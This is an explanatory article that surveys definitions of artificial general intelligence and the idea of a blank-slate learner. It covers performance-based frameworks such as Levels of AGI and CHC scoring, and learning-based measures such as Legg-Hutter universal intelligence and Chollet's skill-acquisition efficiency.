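# Definitions of general AI and the prospect of a blank-slate learner that directs its own learning

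## What do "general AI" and "blank-slate learner" mean?

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that is competent, or can become competent, at the wide range of tasks people can do. For most of the field's history, working AI systems were narrow, meaning that each did one job. *Artificial general intelligence*, from the engineers' association IEEE, lists translation, protein structure prediction and game play as typical jobs. A system that does one of these well cannot apply what it has learned to the others. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not play draughts.

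A blank-slate learner starts with little prior structure or knowledge and gets its competence from experience. The term describes a system's starting point, whereas AGI describes the abilities it ends up with, so neither implies the other. Researchers have nonetheless combined the two ideas since the field began, hoping that a simple machine would become general if given the right experience. A more ambitious hope is that the machine would also decide what to learn.

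Generality is also different from skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else. The first large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, were barely articulate, yet people could ask them almost any kind of question. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, uses these examples to argue that breadth and level of intelligence are independent. Much of the confusion about AGI comes from treating them as the same thing.

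### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud (1997), *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could start an arms race that no country could safely stay out of. Gubrud, who was at the University of Maryland, wrote the paper for a nanotechnology conference, and only part of it was about AI. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. He added that such systems need not be conscious or resemble a brain.

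This definition combines performance, such as standing in for people in a mine or a command post, with learning, the ability to acquire knowledge. Later authors separated the two. A machine with a vast stock of ready-made skills might run a mine well without being able to learn anything new.

Gubrud's phrase went almost unnoticed, and the name caught on after others came up with it independently. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", which they knew would annoy researchers working on other kinds of AI. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls emailing friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel had two objections to the obvious alternative, "strong AI", which the futurist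 Ray Kurzweil was using. It implied that existing systems such as Deep Blue were weak, which seemed unfair, and the philosopher John Searle had already used the phrase in a different sense, concerning whether machines have minds. "General" had the further advantage of recalling the *g* factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel concedes that the word overstates the case, since any real system will be better at some kinds of problem than others.

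Springer published Goertzel and Pennachin's book in November 2006. That year Goertzel and a colleague, Bruce Klein, held a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, and an annual conference followed from 2008. Goertzel later told Luke Muehlhauser in an interview that the workshop showed him how many AI researchers had kept their ambitions for general AI private because they feared for their reputations. Researchers in the new field did not agree on a definition. In an introduction to a later volume, Wang and Goertzel described intelligence in the AGI sense as a general-purpose capability that extends to fundamentally new areas, but said that its precise definition was part of what the field studied.

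People still disagree about what AGI means, and those arguing now include company executives. Their claims about when it arrived depend on how they define it. OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived, or become imminent, with the release of its model Astra on September 3, 2026. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI had come years before, with the first language models, and that many people who say "AGI" today mean superintelligence, an AI well beyond human ability.

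### White paper and the child machine

The idea of the mind as a blank slate dates back at least to Aristotle, who compared the mind to the wax tablets that Greek students took notes on and cleared by melting the wax (Buckner, 2023, *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*). The best-known version is Locke's. In *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), he asked readers to suppose the mind to be "white paper, void of all characters", and argued that all its contents come from experience, either through the senses or through "reflection", by which he meant the mind's notice of its own operations, such as doubting, reasoning and willing.

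That second source matters because it requires the mind to have operations it can notice. Locke attributes these operations to powers "intrinsical and proper" to the mind. His newborn has no ideas, but it has the faculties to perceive, remember and compare. It is also passive, at least at first. Locke writes that the mind can no more refuse the simple ideas that the senses deliver than a mirror can refuse an image.

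The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) turned the metaphor into an engineering proposal. He wanted a program that could pass for a person in written conversation, and guessed that it would need at most about a billion binary digits. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers would need fifty years to write it, if they discarded nothing. He thought it would be quicker to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook: "Rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets."

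The little mechanism has to do a fair amount. The machine must respond to reward and punishment, becoming more likely to repeat what it did just before a reward and less likely to repeat what it did just before a punishment. Turing saw that this was not enough, because the amount of information that reaches a pupil this way cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He imagined a child trying to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess. Identifying a single letter of the alphabet would take four or five yes-or-no answers. The machine therefore also needs what he called "unemotional" channels, through which a teacher can give it orders in some language, and a way of acting on those orders.

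Turing also thought it wise to include a random element in the learning machine. He described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. Where many solutions exist, random trials may find one sooner than a systematic search that starts in a region with none. He considered legs and eyes optional, citing Helen Keller's education. He left open whether to make the machine as simple as possible or to give it a complete system of logical inference from the start.

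Turing also did not expect anyone to get the child machine right the first time. The experimenter would try one design, see how well it learned, and try another, using judgement to do faster what natural selection does slowly. So even in Turing's original proposal, finding the right starting structure is part of the work. Turing described it only as a "hope" that a child's brain contains little mechanism, and he gave no evidence from actual children. He had tried to teach one such machine himself and did not consider the attempt a real success.

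### How machines learn

In most current systems the place of the blank sheets belongs to the weights, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A toy model might have just one weight, *w*, and predict the price of a flat from its floor area:

price = *w* × area

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on examples. Suppose *w* starts at 1,000 and the first example is a flat of 40 square metres that sold for 200,000. The model predicts 40,000, which is far too low, so training raises *w* a little and moves on to the next flat. After enough sales, *w* settles near 5,000. Large language models are trained on the same principle, but they have billions of weights or more.

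The toy model also has an inductive bias, or prior, which is something that favours some generalisations over others before the learner has seen the data. Here the bias lies in the formula, which allows only straight lines through zero. A single sale is therefore enough for the model to predict the price of every flat in the city. Many other curves fit that sale equally well, including ones on which large flats cost less per square metre, but the formula had already ruled them out.

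Pretraining is the first phase of training a large model, in which the model usually learns to predict human-written text. Given "The capital of Kenya is", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts the weights to make "Nairobi" more likely. Predicting billions of sentences well requires a lot of knowledge about the world as well as grammar, so training on one narrow task can produce a broad system.

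Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward. The rule that assigns the reward is called the reward function. For example, a program learning noughts and crosses might receive 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This is Turing's scheme of reward and punishment, and his complaint that it conveys little information still applies. The program receives only one of three scores for a whole game, and the score does not identify the move that lost it.

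In-context learning, by contrast, doesn't change the model's weights. A user might tell a language model that in an invented language *meru* means "river", *meruka* means "rivers" and *tovi* means "stone", then ask for the word for "stones". A capable model will answer *tovika*. It has picked up the plural rule from the examples, but it won't have that rule in a new conversation that lacks them. Whether this counts as learning in the full sense matters for several definitions of general AI.

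### Three ways of being blank

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of blank-slate claims, has put the dispute into a formula that Buckner quotes:

cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*)

Here *a* stands for the learner's algorithms, *r* for the formats in which it represents things, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. As Marcus reads it, the blank-slate view sets *k* and *r* to zero, reduces *a* to something like a rule for adjusting weights after a reward, and leaves everything else to *e*. Buckner objects that almost nobody has believed this. A mind with no structure would learn essentially nothing from experience. Even the behaviourists, the twentieth-century psychologists who explained behaviour by conditioning, assumed many inborn needs, senses and reflexes.

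Buckner has the stronger historical argument, given what Locke wrote about faculties. The formula is still useful because it shows that "blank" can refer to different letters. A system with no human data is blank in part of *e*, because its experience includes none of people's writings, games or demonstrations. A system with no built-in domain knowledge is blank in *k*, because its engineers have given it no facts or rules about the subject it has to learn. A system with no inductive bias would also have to be blank in *a* and *r*, favouring no generalisation over any other, and there are formal reasons to think that such a system could not learn at all.

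Real systems are blank in some of these senses but not others. A team at the AI company DeepMind described its game-playing program AlphaZero as "tabula rasa". The program studied no human games, but its designers supplied the rules, so it started without human data but with some domain knowledge. A language model at the start of pretraining is close to the opposite case. Its weights are random and nobody has written any grammar or geography into it, but it then learns almost entirely from human text. Neither system is free of inductive bias, because each has a particular architecture and training procedure. How blank a system is also depends on when it is assessed. The same language model is nearly empty on the first day of pretraining but far from empty a few months later, when someone gives it an unfamiliar puzzle.

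### What a learner might choose

How blank a system is at the start doesn't determine who directs its learning afterwards. In self-directed learning, the system rather than its engineers chooses its data, tasks or goals. "Chooses" here means that the system's own computation determines the choice, which need not imply anything like free will.

Choosing data gives a system the least freedom of these. A version of the flat-price model might request the price of a 200-square-metre flat because its data includes none above 80, but engineers still set its task of predicting prices. A system that chooses tasks has more freedom. A robot learning to handle kitchenware might push cups around until it stops improving and then switch to lifting them, without an engineer scheduling the change. Choosing goals would mean deciding what counts as success, and it is hard to say what that would amount to in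 a machine. A reinforcement learner needs a reward function before it can learn anything, and normally a person writes it. If that person writes a reward for novelty, the program may pick its own tasks indefinitely, but they all serve the goal that the person chose.

A blank-slate learner that directs its own education all the way to general competence is a stronger proposal than either Locke or Turing made. Locke described an infant that takes in what its senses deliver. Turing described a machine with a teacher who gives orders such as "Do your homework now", although he allowed that the machine might work out for itself some of the rules about which line of reasoning to try next.

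Judging that proposal requires answering three questions. The first is whether "general" means being able to do what people can do or being able to learn it. The second is whether generality requires originality. Turing opened his discussion of learning machines with Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what we tell it to do. In September 2026 Goertzel was still saying something similar about Astra, which in his experience did only things he could do himself, though faster, and lacked a creative spark. The third question is whether a system can become general from little data. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet, and that it would have read far less than a person has.

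## Which definitions measure performance against people?

Many definitions of AGI set a standard of performance by comparison with people. Under these definitions, how a system acquired its abilities doesn't matter. A program that learned Portuguese from experience would get the same mark for the same translation as one whose engineers had built in a dictionary and a grammar.

The early definitions were informal. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. The "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that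 machines would keep struggling with them. AGI came to mean mastery of mental tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

### Paid work and profit

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that performs well only with a person operating it, and "most" leaves room for some jobs that machines do badly. "Economically valuable" ties the definition to the labour market, which changes over time. Observatories once paid people to do arithmetic, for example, but machines took over that work and the job no longer exists. A system that automated many occupations might therefore still fall short of the threshold if people's paid work shifted towards whatever the system did badly.

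Surveys of AI researchers use a stricter standard called high-level machine intelligence, which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Because cost is part of the definition, cheaper electricity could make a system qualify with no change in its abilities. In a large 2023 survey, the median estimate was 2047 for this milestone and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that full automation also requires businesses to deploy the machines. They add that the framing of a question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. The survey is good evidence that the choice of definition can move an estimated date by decades, though it is too old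 to be much use as a forecast.

Definitions of AGI have also had financial consequences. OpenAI's original partnership with Microsoft had an "AGI clause" that would have ended their exclusive arrangement once OpenAI achieved AGI, according to the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. The two companies reportedly counted a system as AGI if it could generate $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 OpenAI announced a revised agreement under which it would share revenue with Microsoft until an expert panel verified AGI. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, from April 2026, says the payments run through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded that these terms removed the "until AGI" condition.

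Profit is easy to measure but a poor sign of generality. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Definition of AGI* that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can generate billions without being generally intelligent. An expert panel avoids mistaking profit for generality, but its members still need a definition to apply.

### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a grid. One axis is performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, or the range of tasks on which it reaches a given performance level. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the percentiles for the upper levels, and Scientific American quotes the wording for level 1.

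| Level | Name | Performance required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | None |
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2 | Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4 | Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than all people |

A system at any of these levels can be narrow or general. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is a narrow system at the virtuoso level. To count as general, a system must handle a "wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". The scheme therefore includes learning only as one of the abilities it rates. Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT at level 1 of the general column and called it "emerging AGI". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) matches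 most earlier uses of "AGI" to level 2.

Two columns measure breadth only coarsely. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a middle column, "broad", for systems that handle diverse tasks across several domains. Scientific American noted that Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks to use, how many would make a system general, or how to measure the human skill levels. Morris called the choice of tasks "an active area of research".

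*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), by a later Google DeepMind team, takes up part of that work and divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. Testers would give the same unpublished tasks to the AI system and a large sample of people under the same conditions, then calculate the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. They would report the ten results separately, with no overall score. Burnell and colleagues illustrated the method only with hypothetical systems. They found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning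 and social cognition.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a system that at least equals the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They measure this with the kinds of test that psychologists use on people, and give the result as a single number.

Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the basis for most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists gave many mental tests to large numbers of people and looked for scores that rise and fall together. If people who recall lists of words well also tend to recall lists of numbers well, a common memory ability may explain both. Factor analysis, the statistical method for finding such groupings, produced a three-layer hierarchy, with the *g* factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and short-term memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities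 at the bottom. One version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes how Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six that are physical or sensory, including smell and touch, and built their ten domains from the rest.

Each domain is worth 10 points, which the framework divides among narrower skills. In reasoning, for example, induction earns up to 4 points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe) 2 each, and planning and adaptation 1 each. A score of 100 means AGI. Anyone can grade a model by hand, because the framework specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. The table gives the scores for two older OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

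| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
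| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film from last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Mitchell objects to using human tests in this way. When a person does well on the bar exam, we can infer a good deal about their other abilities, because these abilities tend to occur together in people. We can infer much less from a machine's score, because the machine may be repeating its training data. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this objection. They recommend rewording questions to catch memorised answers, and they test narrow abilities one at a time so that a strength in one is less likely to hide a weakness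 in another.

The more awkward problem is that factor analysis finds only abilities on which people differ. If every healthy adult had some ability to the same degree, factor analysis would not reveal it, and a machine could lack it and still get full marks. GPT-5's profile is a reason to take this possibility seriously, because it combines full marks in mathematics with no memory of yesterday, which one would not expect in a well-educated adult.

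### What an average hides

A hypothetical system that scores 90 per cent in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage averages 81 per cent across the ten, the same as a system that scores 81 per cent in every domain. They would be very different office assistants, because someone would have to explain the job to the first one again every morning. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a total of 90 could have "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

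Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the average itself. For domain scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, the generalised mean is

*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) ÷ 10)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* penalise uneven profiles more heavily. As *p* approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. At *p* = −1, it gives the harmonic mean. Both of these means are zero if any domain scores zero. The first invented system therefore scores 81 on the ordinary average but 0 on the other two, while the second scores 81 for every value of *p*.

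To keep a zero from reducing the mean to zero, Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number, then averages the results for all values of *p* between −1 and 1. On this measure GPT-4 gets 7 per cent and GPT-5 gets 24. The direction of the correction is sensible, but its size is partly arbitrary. The first invented system's geometric mean is 57 if one percentage point replaces its zero, but 23 if a ten-thousandth of a point does. Fourati also argues that 24 is close to GPT-5's score on a hard set of reasoning puzzles, but this is weak support because the percentage of puzzles solved and the percentage of the way to AGI are different quantities.

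The equal weights can be criticised in a similar way. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20 per cent each and the other seven domains shared the remaining 40, GPT-5's total would rise from 57 to 74. If the three memory domains got the extra weight instead, it would fall to 44. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to favour breadth and accept that other schemes could be reasonable. The choice does not affect their threshold, because a system with full marks in every domain scores 100 under any weighting and under any of Fourati's means. The weights affect only claims about how close a system has come to that threshold.

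### Which people?

Definitions differ widely in which people they use as the standard. Morris and colleagues compare systems first with unskilled people and then with skilled adults. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a definition that requires a system to outperform the smartest humans. Majumdar argues in *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point because people differ in culture, schooling and access to tools. Majumdar adds that people are not general in any formal sense, since they fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a machine.

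Naming the sample resolves much of this. "Better than 60 per cent of these people" is clear once testers specify who takes the test and under what conditions. But few individuals may meet such a standard in every faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. They are related, so the true share is larger, but it is still below half. A system as competent as skilled adults in most occupations would also have a wider range of skills than any one person, because nobody is trained in most occupations. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid combining different people's skills by asking for the abilities of one individual, but they concede that a score of 100 represents mastery across all the tested areas, not just a college degree. Passing such a test would be good evidence of a human range of abilities, but failing it would prove less,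 since most people would fail too.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She thinks abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly, but their quickly changing minds make them poor long-term planners. This is a reason not to treat intelligence as a single quantity or measure AGI with a single score. The objection is weaker against a profile of abilities, which can record quick learning and poor planning separately.

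### Which tasks?

Majumdar's more general argument is that no single-sentence definition of AGI names a well-defined property. "Able to solve any problem" is impossible if it covers every problem, because some problems are provably beyond any algorithm. If the definition covers only a restricted class of problems, then the restriction does all the work. In Majumdar's notation, the generality of a system *A* is an average:

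*G*(*A*) = E[Π(τ, *A*; *B*)], with tasks τ drawn from μ

Here Π is the system's performance on a task, *B* is its budget of time, computing power and other resources, and μ is the distribution that sets how often each kind of task comes up. Without μ, the average is undefined. A system that scores 95 on desk work and 20 on housework has a generality of 87.5 if nine tasks in ten are desk work, but 57.5 if only half are.

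This is right, but it is a reason to publish the task list, not to give up on definitions. Majumdar also argues that arbitrarily small changes to the mix of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as AGI. That depends on what "small" means. If each task is scored from 0 to 1 and 1 per cent of the tasks change, the average can move by at most 0.01, so the verdict can change only for a system already that close to the pass mark. Slightly rewording every task is a more serious threat, because a brittle system might fail many of them.

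Choosing the list still involves judgement. Leaving out physical skills makes AGI much easier to reach. Hendrycks and colleagues say they left these out to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". OpenAI's charter doesn't exclude physical work, and a lot of economically valuable work involves lifting, fixing or cleaning things.

### Could a system pass without learning?

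OpenAI's charter doesn't require learning, so a model whose weights never change after training and which keeps nothing between conversations would qualify if it outperformed people at most paid work. That may be hard without learning, since many jobs involve months of picking up an employer's habits and systems. The model would fail the test from Hendrycks and colleagues because it would score zero in long-term memory storage. It would also do badly on the learning faculty in the framework from Burnell and colleagues, who want AI systems to acquire new skills over time and retain them.

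The case is harder if the same model saves a file after each conversation and rereads its files before the next one. It could then describe last weekend's film, which is all that the memory test requires. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that feeding a model ever longer records takes a lot of computation and breaks down over weeks of accumulated work, and they suggest a module that keeps adjusting the weights instead. But they define the ability by its tasks, so if the files worked well enough, they would have to award the points. Burnell and colleagues are less concerned with the mechanism. They would test the whole system with its built-in tools, while making sure that a test of memory doesn't become a test of web search.

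Even when these frameworks require learning, they give it little weight. Hendrycks and colleagues assign one point in a hundred to adaptation, their term for working out an unstated rule from feedback. The AI researcher François Chollet, by contrast, would base the whole definition on how efficiently a system learns.

### A contested concept

Aguilera Briones doubts that better tests will end the argument. The philosopher W. B. Gallie used the term "essentially contested concepts" for ideas, many from politics, art and morality, that competent users dispute endlessly because the words both describe and appraise. "Intelligence" has some of these features, since calling a system generally intelligent is partly praise, and people disagree about what deserves it. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether the word meets all of Gallie's conditions, one of which is that all sides recognise a shared example.

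To show how much verdicts depend on definitions, Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The test used evidence from 2024 and 2025 and compared the claim against six positions. Current systems qualified as AGI only under the definition based on task performance, and not under those based on levels, psychological testing or learning efficiency. The economic definition could not be applied without data on machines replacing workers, and the sixth position rules out yes-or-no answers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement. Aguilera Briones also recommends asking who wrote a definition, who profits from it and who may revise it. Those questions clearly apply to the "AGI clause", since both parties to the contract had a financial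 interest in whether a system counted as AGI.

Precise definitions can still be useful. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, a companion article to *A Definition of AGI*, presents an exact specification as a starting point for debating AGI on the same terms. For example, people who disagree about whether GPT-5 was halfway to AGI can agree that it could not remember a film from the previous weekend.

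## Which definitions measure the ability to learn?

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, contrasts two old descriptions of AI. In 1968, Marvin Minsky described AI as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence in a person. The other description, based on John McCarthy's work, is of machines that can do tasks they have never seen and that nobody prepared them for. Definitions that compare a system's performance with people's mostly follow Minsky. Those that follow McCarthy treat generality as a capacity to acquire skills, so the number of skills a system already has doesn't determine how well it does under them.

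### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to any agent, whether a person, a dog or a program. They condensed dozens of informal definitions into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed this definition as a formula.

In their framework, an agent acts, and its environment responds with an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and it keeps the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one. If they are biased, an agent that keeps count over many rounds can discover this and change its guess. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it usually has to learn in order to do well.

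The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in *E*

*E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. *K*(μ) is the complexity of the environment, and 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the environment's weight in the sum.

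*K* stands for Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A string of a trillion random digits almost certainly has high complexity, since no program much shorter than the string will print it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

Some weighting like this is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would count as a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

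A toy version with three environments and two agents shows how the sum works. The values of *K* are invented and much smaller than real ones.

| Environment | *K* | Weight | *V* for a chess program | *V* for a simple learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two buttons always pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Switching buttons every turn pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |

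The chess program scores 0.1/4 + 0.1/8 + 1/1,024, or about 0.038, of which perfect chess contributes less than 0.001. The learner cannot play chess, but it scores 0.9/4 + 0.8/8, or 0.325, more than eight times as much.

Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, a real chess machine, below a very basic learner that records which actions have led to rewards after each observation and usually repeats the best one. A version that remembers its last two moves ranks higher, and one that also plans two moves ahead ranks higher still. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, ranks highest. They leave open where a person would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, so they speculate that some learning algorithms might not be far behind people.

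### The choice of reference machine

Nobody can calculate Υ for a real system, because no general method can find the shortest program for everything. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not also serve as a test. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, even though no finite set of checks can rule out every regularity. An approximate test could generate environments at random and weight the results by program length. Legg and Veness later worked on building such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

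That reply is fair, but a more damaging problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. The formula therefore assumes a reference machine, an idealised computer with its own language. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, the length of a translator between the two languages. This makes little difference to the complexity of a very long string, but it can change the weights a lot, because ten extra bits divide a weight by 1,024.

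Suppose the new machine has a one-bit command for chess, while the two button games now take 8 and 9 bits. The chess program's score rises to about 0.5 and the learner's falls to about 0.005, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that there is almost no limit to such reversals. In one environment they constructed, the agent's first action leads either to the maximum reward forever or to no reward at all. Some reference machine gives this environment a weight of 0.999, so on that machine the first action alone determines whether an agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001. Other reference machines can bring the score of any computable agent, even one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the maximum, or bring AIXI's score close to zero.

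Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural. Legg and Hutter had conceded in 2007 that the choice of reference machine could change how agents rank, but they expected a switch between two simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Allowing only simple machines doesn't remove the choice, because, as Leike and Hutter point out, someone then has to pick a machine on which to judge simplicity. Universal intelligence was meant to avoid a hand-picked list of tasks, like the distribution without which Majumdar's average is undefined, but in practice the reference machine serves as that list.

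*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter defend this appeal by arguing that their weights reward agents for using the razor well. But someone who prefers simple hypotheses when guessing could still want a score to reflect the environments that matter most in practice, which may not be simple.

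### Skill for a given amount of information

Chollet objects to measuring skill because engineers can get a system to almost any level at a known task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data, and it can still do very badly at the next task. Like Mitchell, he thinks that skill reveals more about a person than about a machine, because people aren't born knowing chess and have to learn it.

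Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". For each task, the score is roughly

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the overall score is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Value is how much the evaluator cares about the task. The formula also averages over the different courses of training that a system might go through.

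The other terms use Kolmogorov complexity again. Let *S* be the shortest program that does the task well enough, *H*(*S*) its length, and *H*(*S* | *x*) the length of the shortest program that can produce *S* with *x* as a free input. Let *I* be the system before training and *T* the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training examples. Then

priors = (*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *I*)) ÷ *H*(*S*)

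generalisation difficulty = *H*(*S* | *I*, *T*) ÷ *H*(*S*)

Priors are the share of the solution that the system starts with. Generalisation difficulty is the share that neither the starting system nor the best summary of its training would supply. Experience is the relevant new information in the training data, added up step by step and divided by *H*(*S*). This excludes noise and anything the system has already absorbed. If a system needs the same information twice before it learns it, that information counts twice, so experience can exceed 1.

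Chollet uses points on a line to show why generalisation matters. Suppose a program learns that −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if above zero". If the next point is −0.1 and its label is "true", that rule fails. A longer program that stores both earlier points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Relying on Occam's razor alone, by choosing the simplest rule that fits past data, can therefore lead to errors on new data.

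In an invented example, two systems learn an unfamiliar card game. Engineers have given system A most of the known tactics, and it plays a million practice games. System B starts with very little and plays fifty.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill (share of games won) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Priors | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Score, if the task's value is 1 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

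System A is the better player, but B is more than four times as intelligent on this measure. Chollet would prefer to compare them at a level of skill that both can reach, such as winning 70 per cent of games. If A also needed more knowledge and practice than B to reach that level, B would still score higher. A system that could play perfectly from the start would have learned nothing, so its generalisation difficulty, and therefore its score, would be zero.

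These quantities, like Υ, can't be computed, so Chollet also proposed a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles don't require knowledge of subjects such as history or French. They use only ideas close to core knowledge, the small set of notions about objects, agents, number and space that some psychologists hold to be innate.

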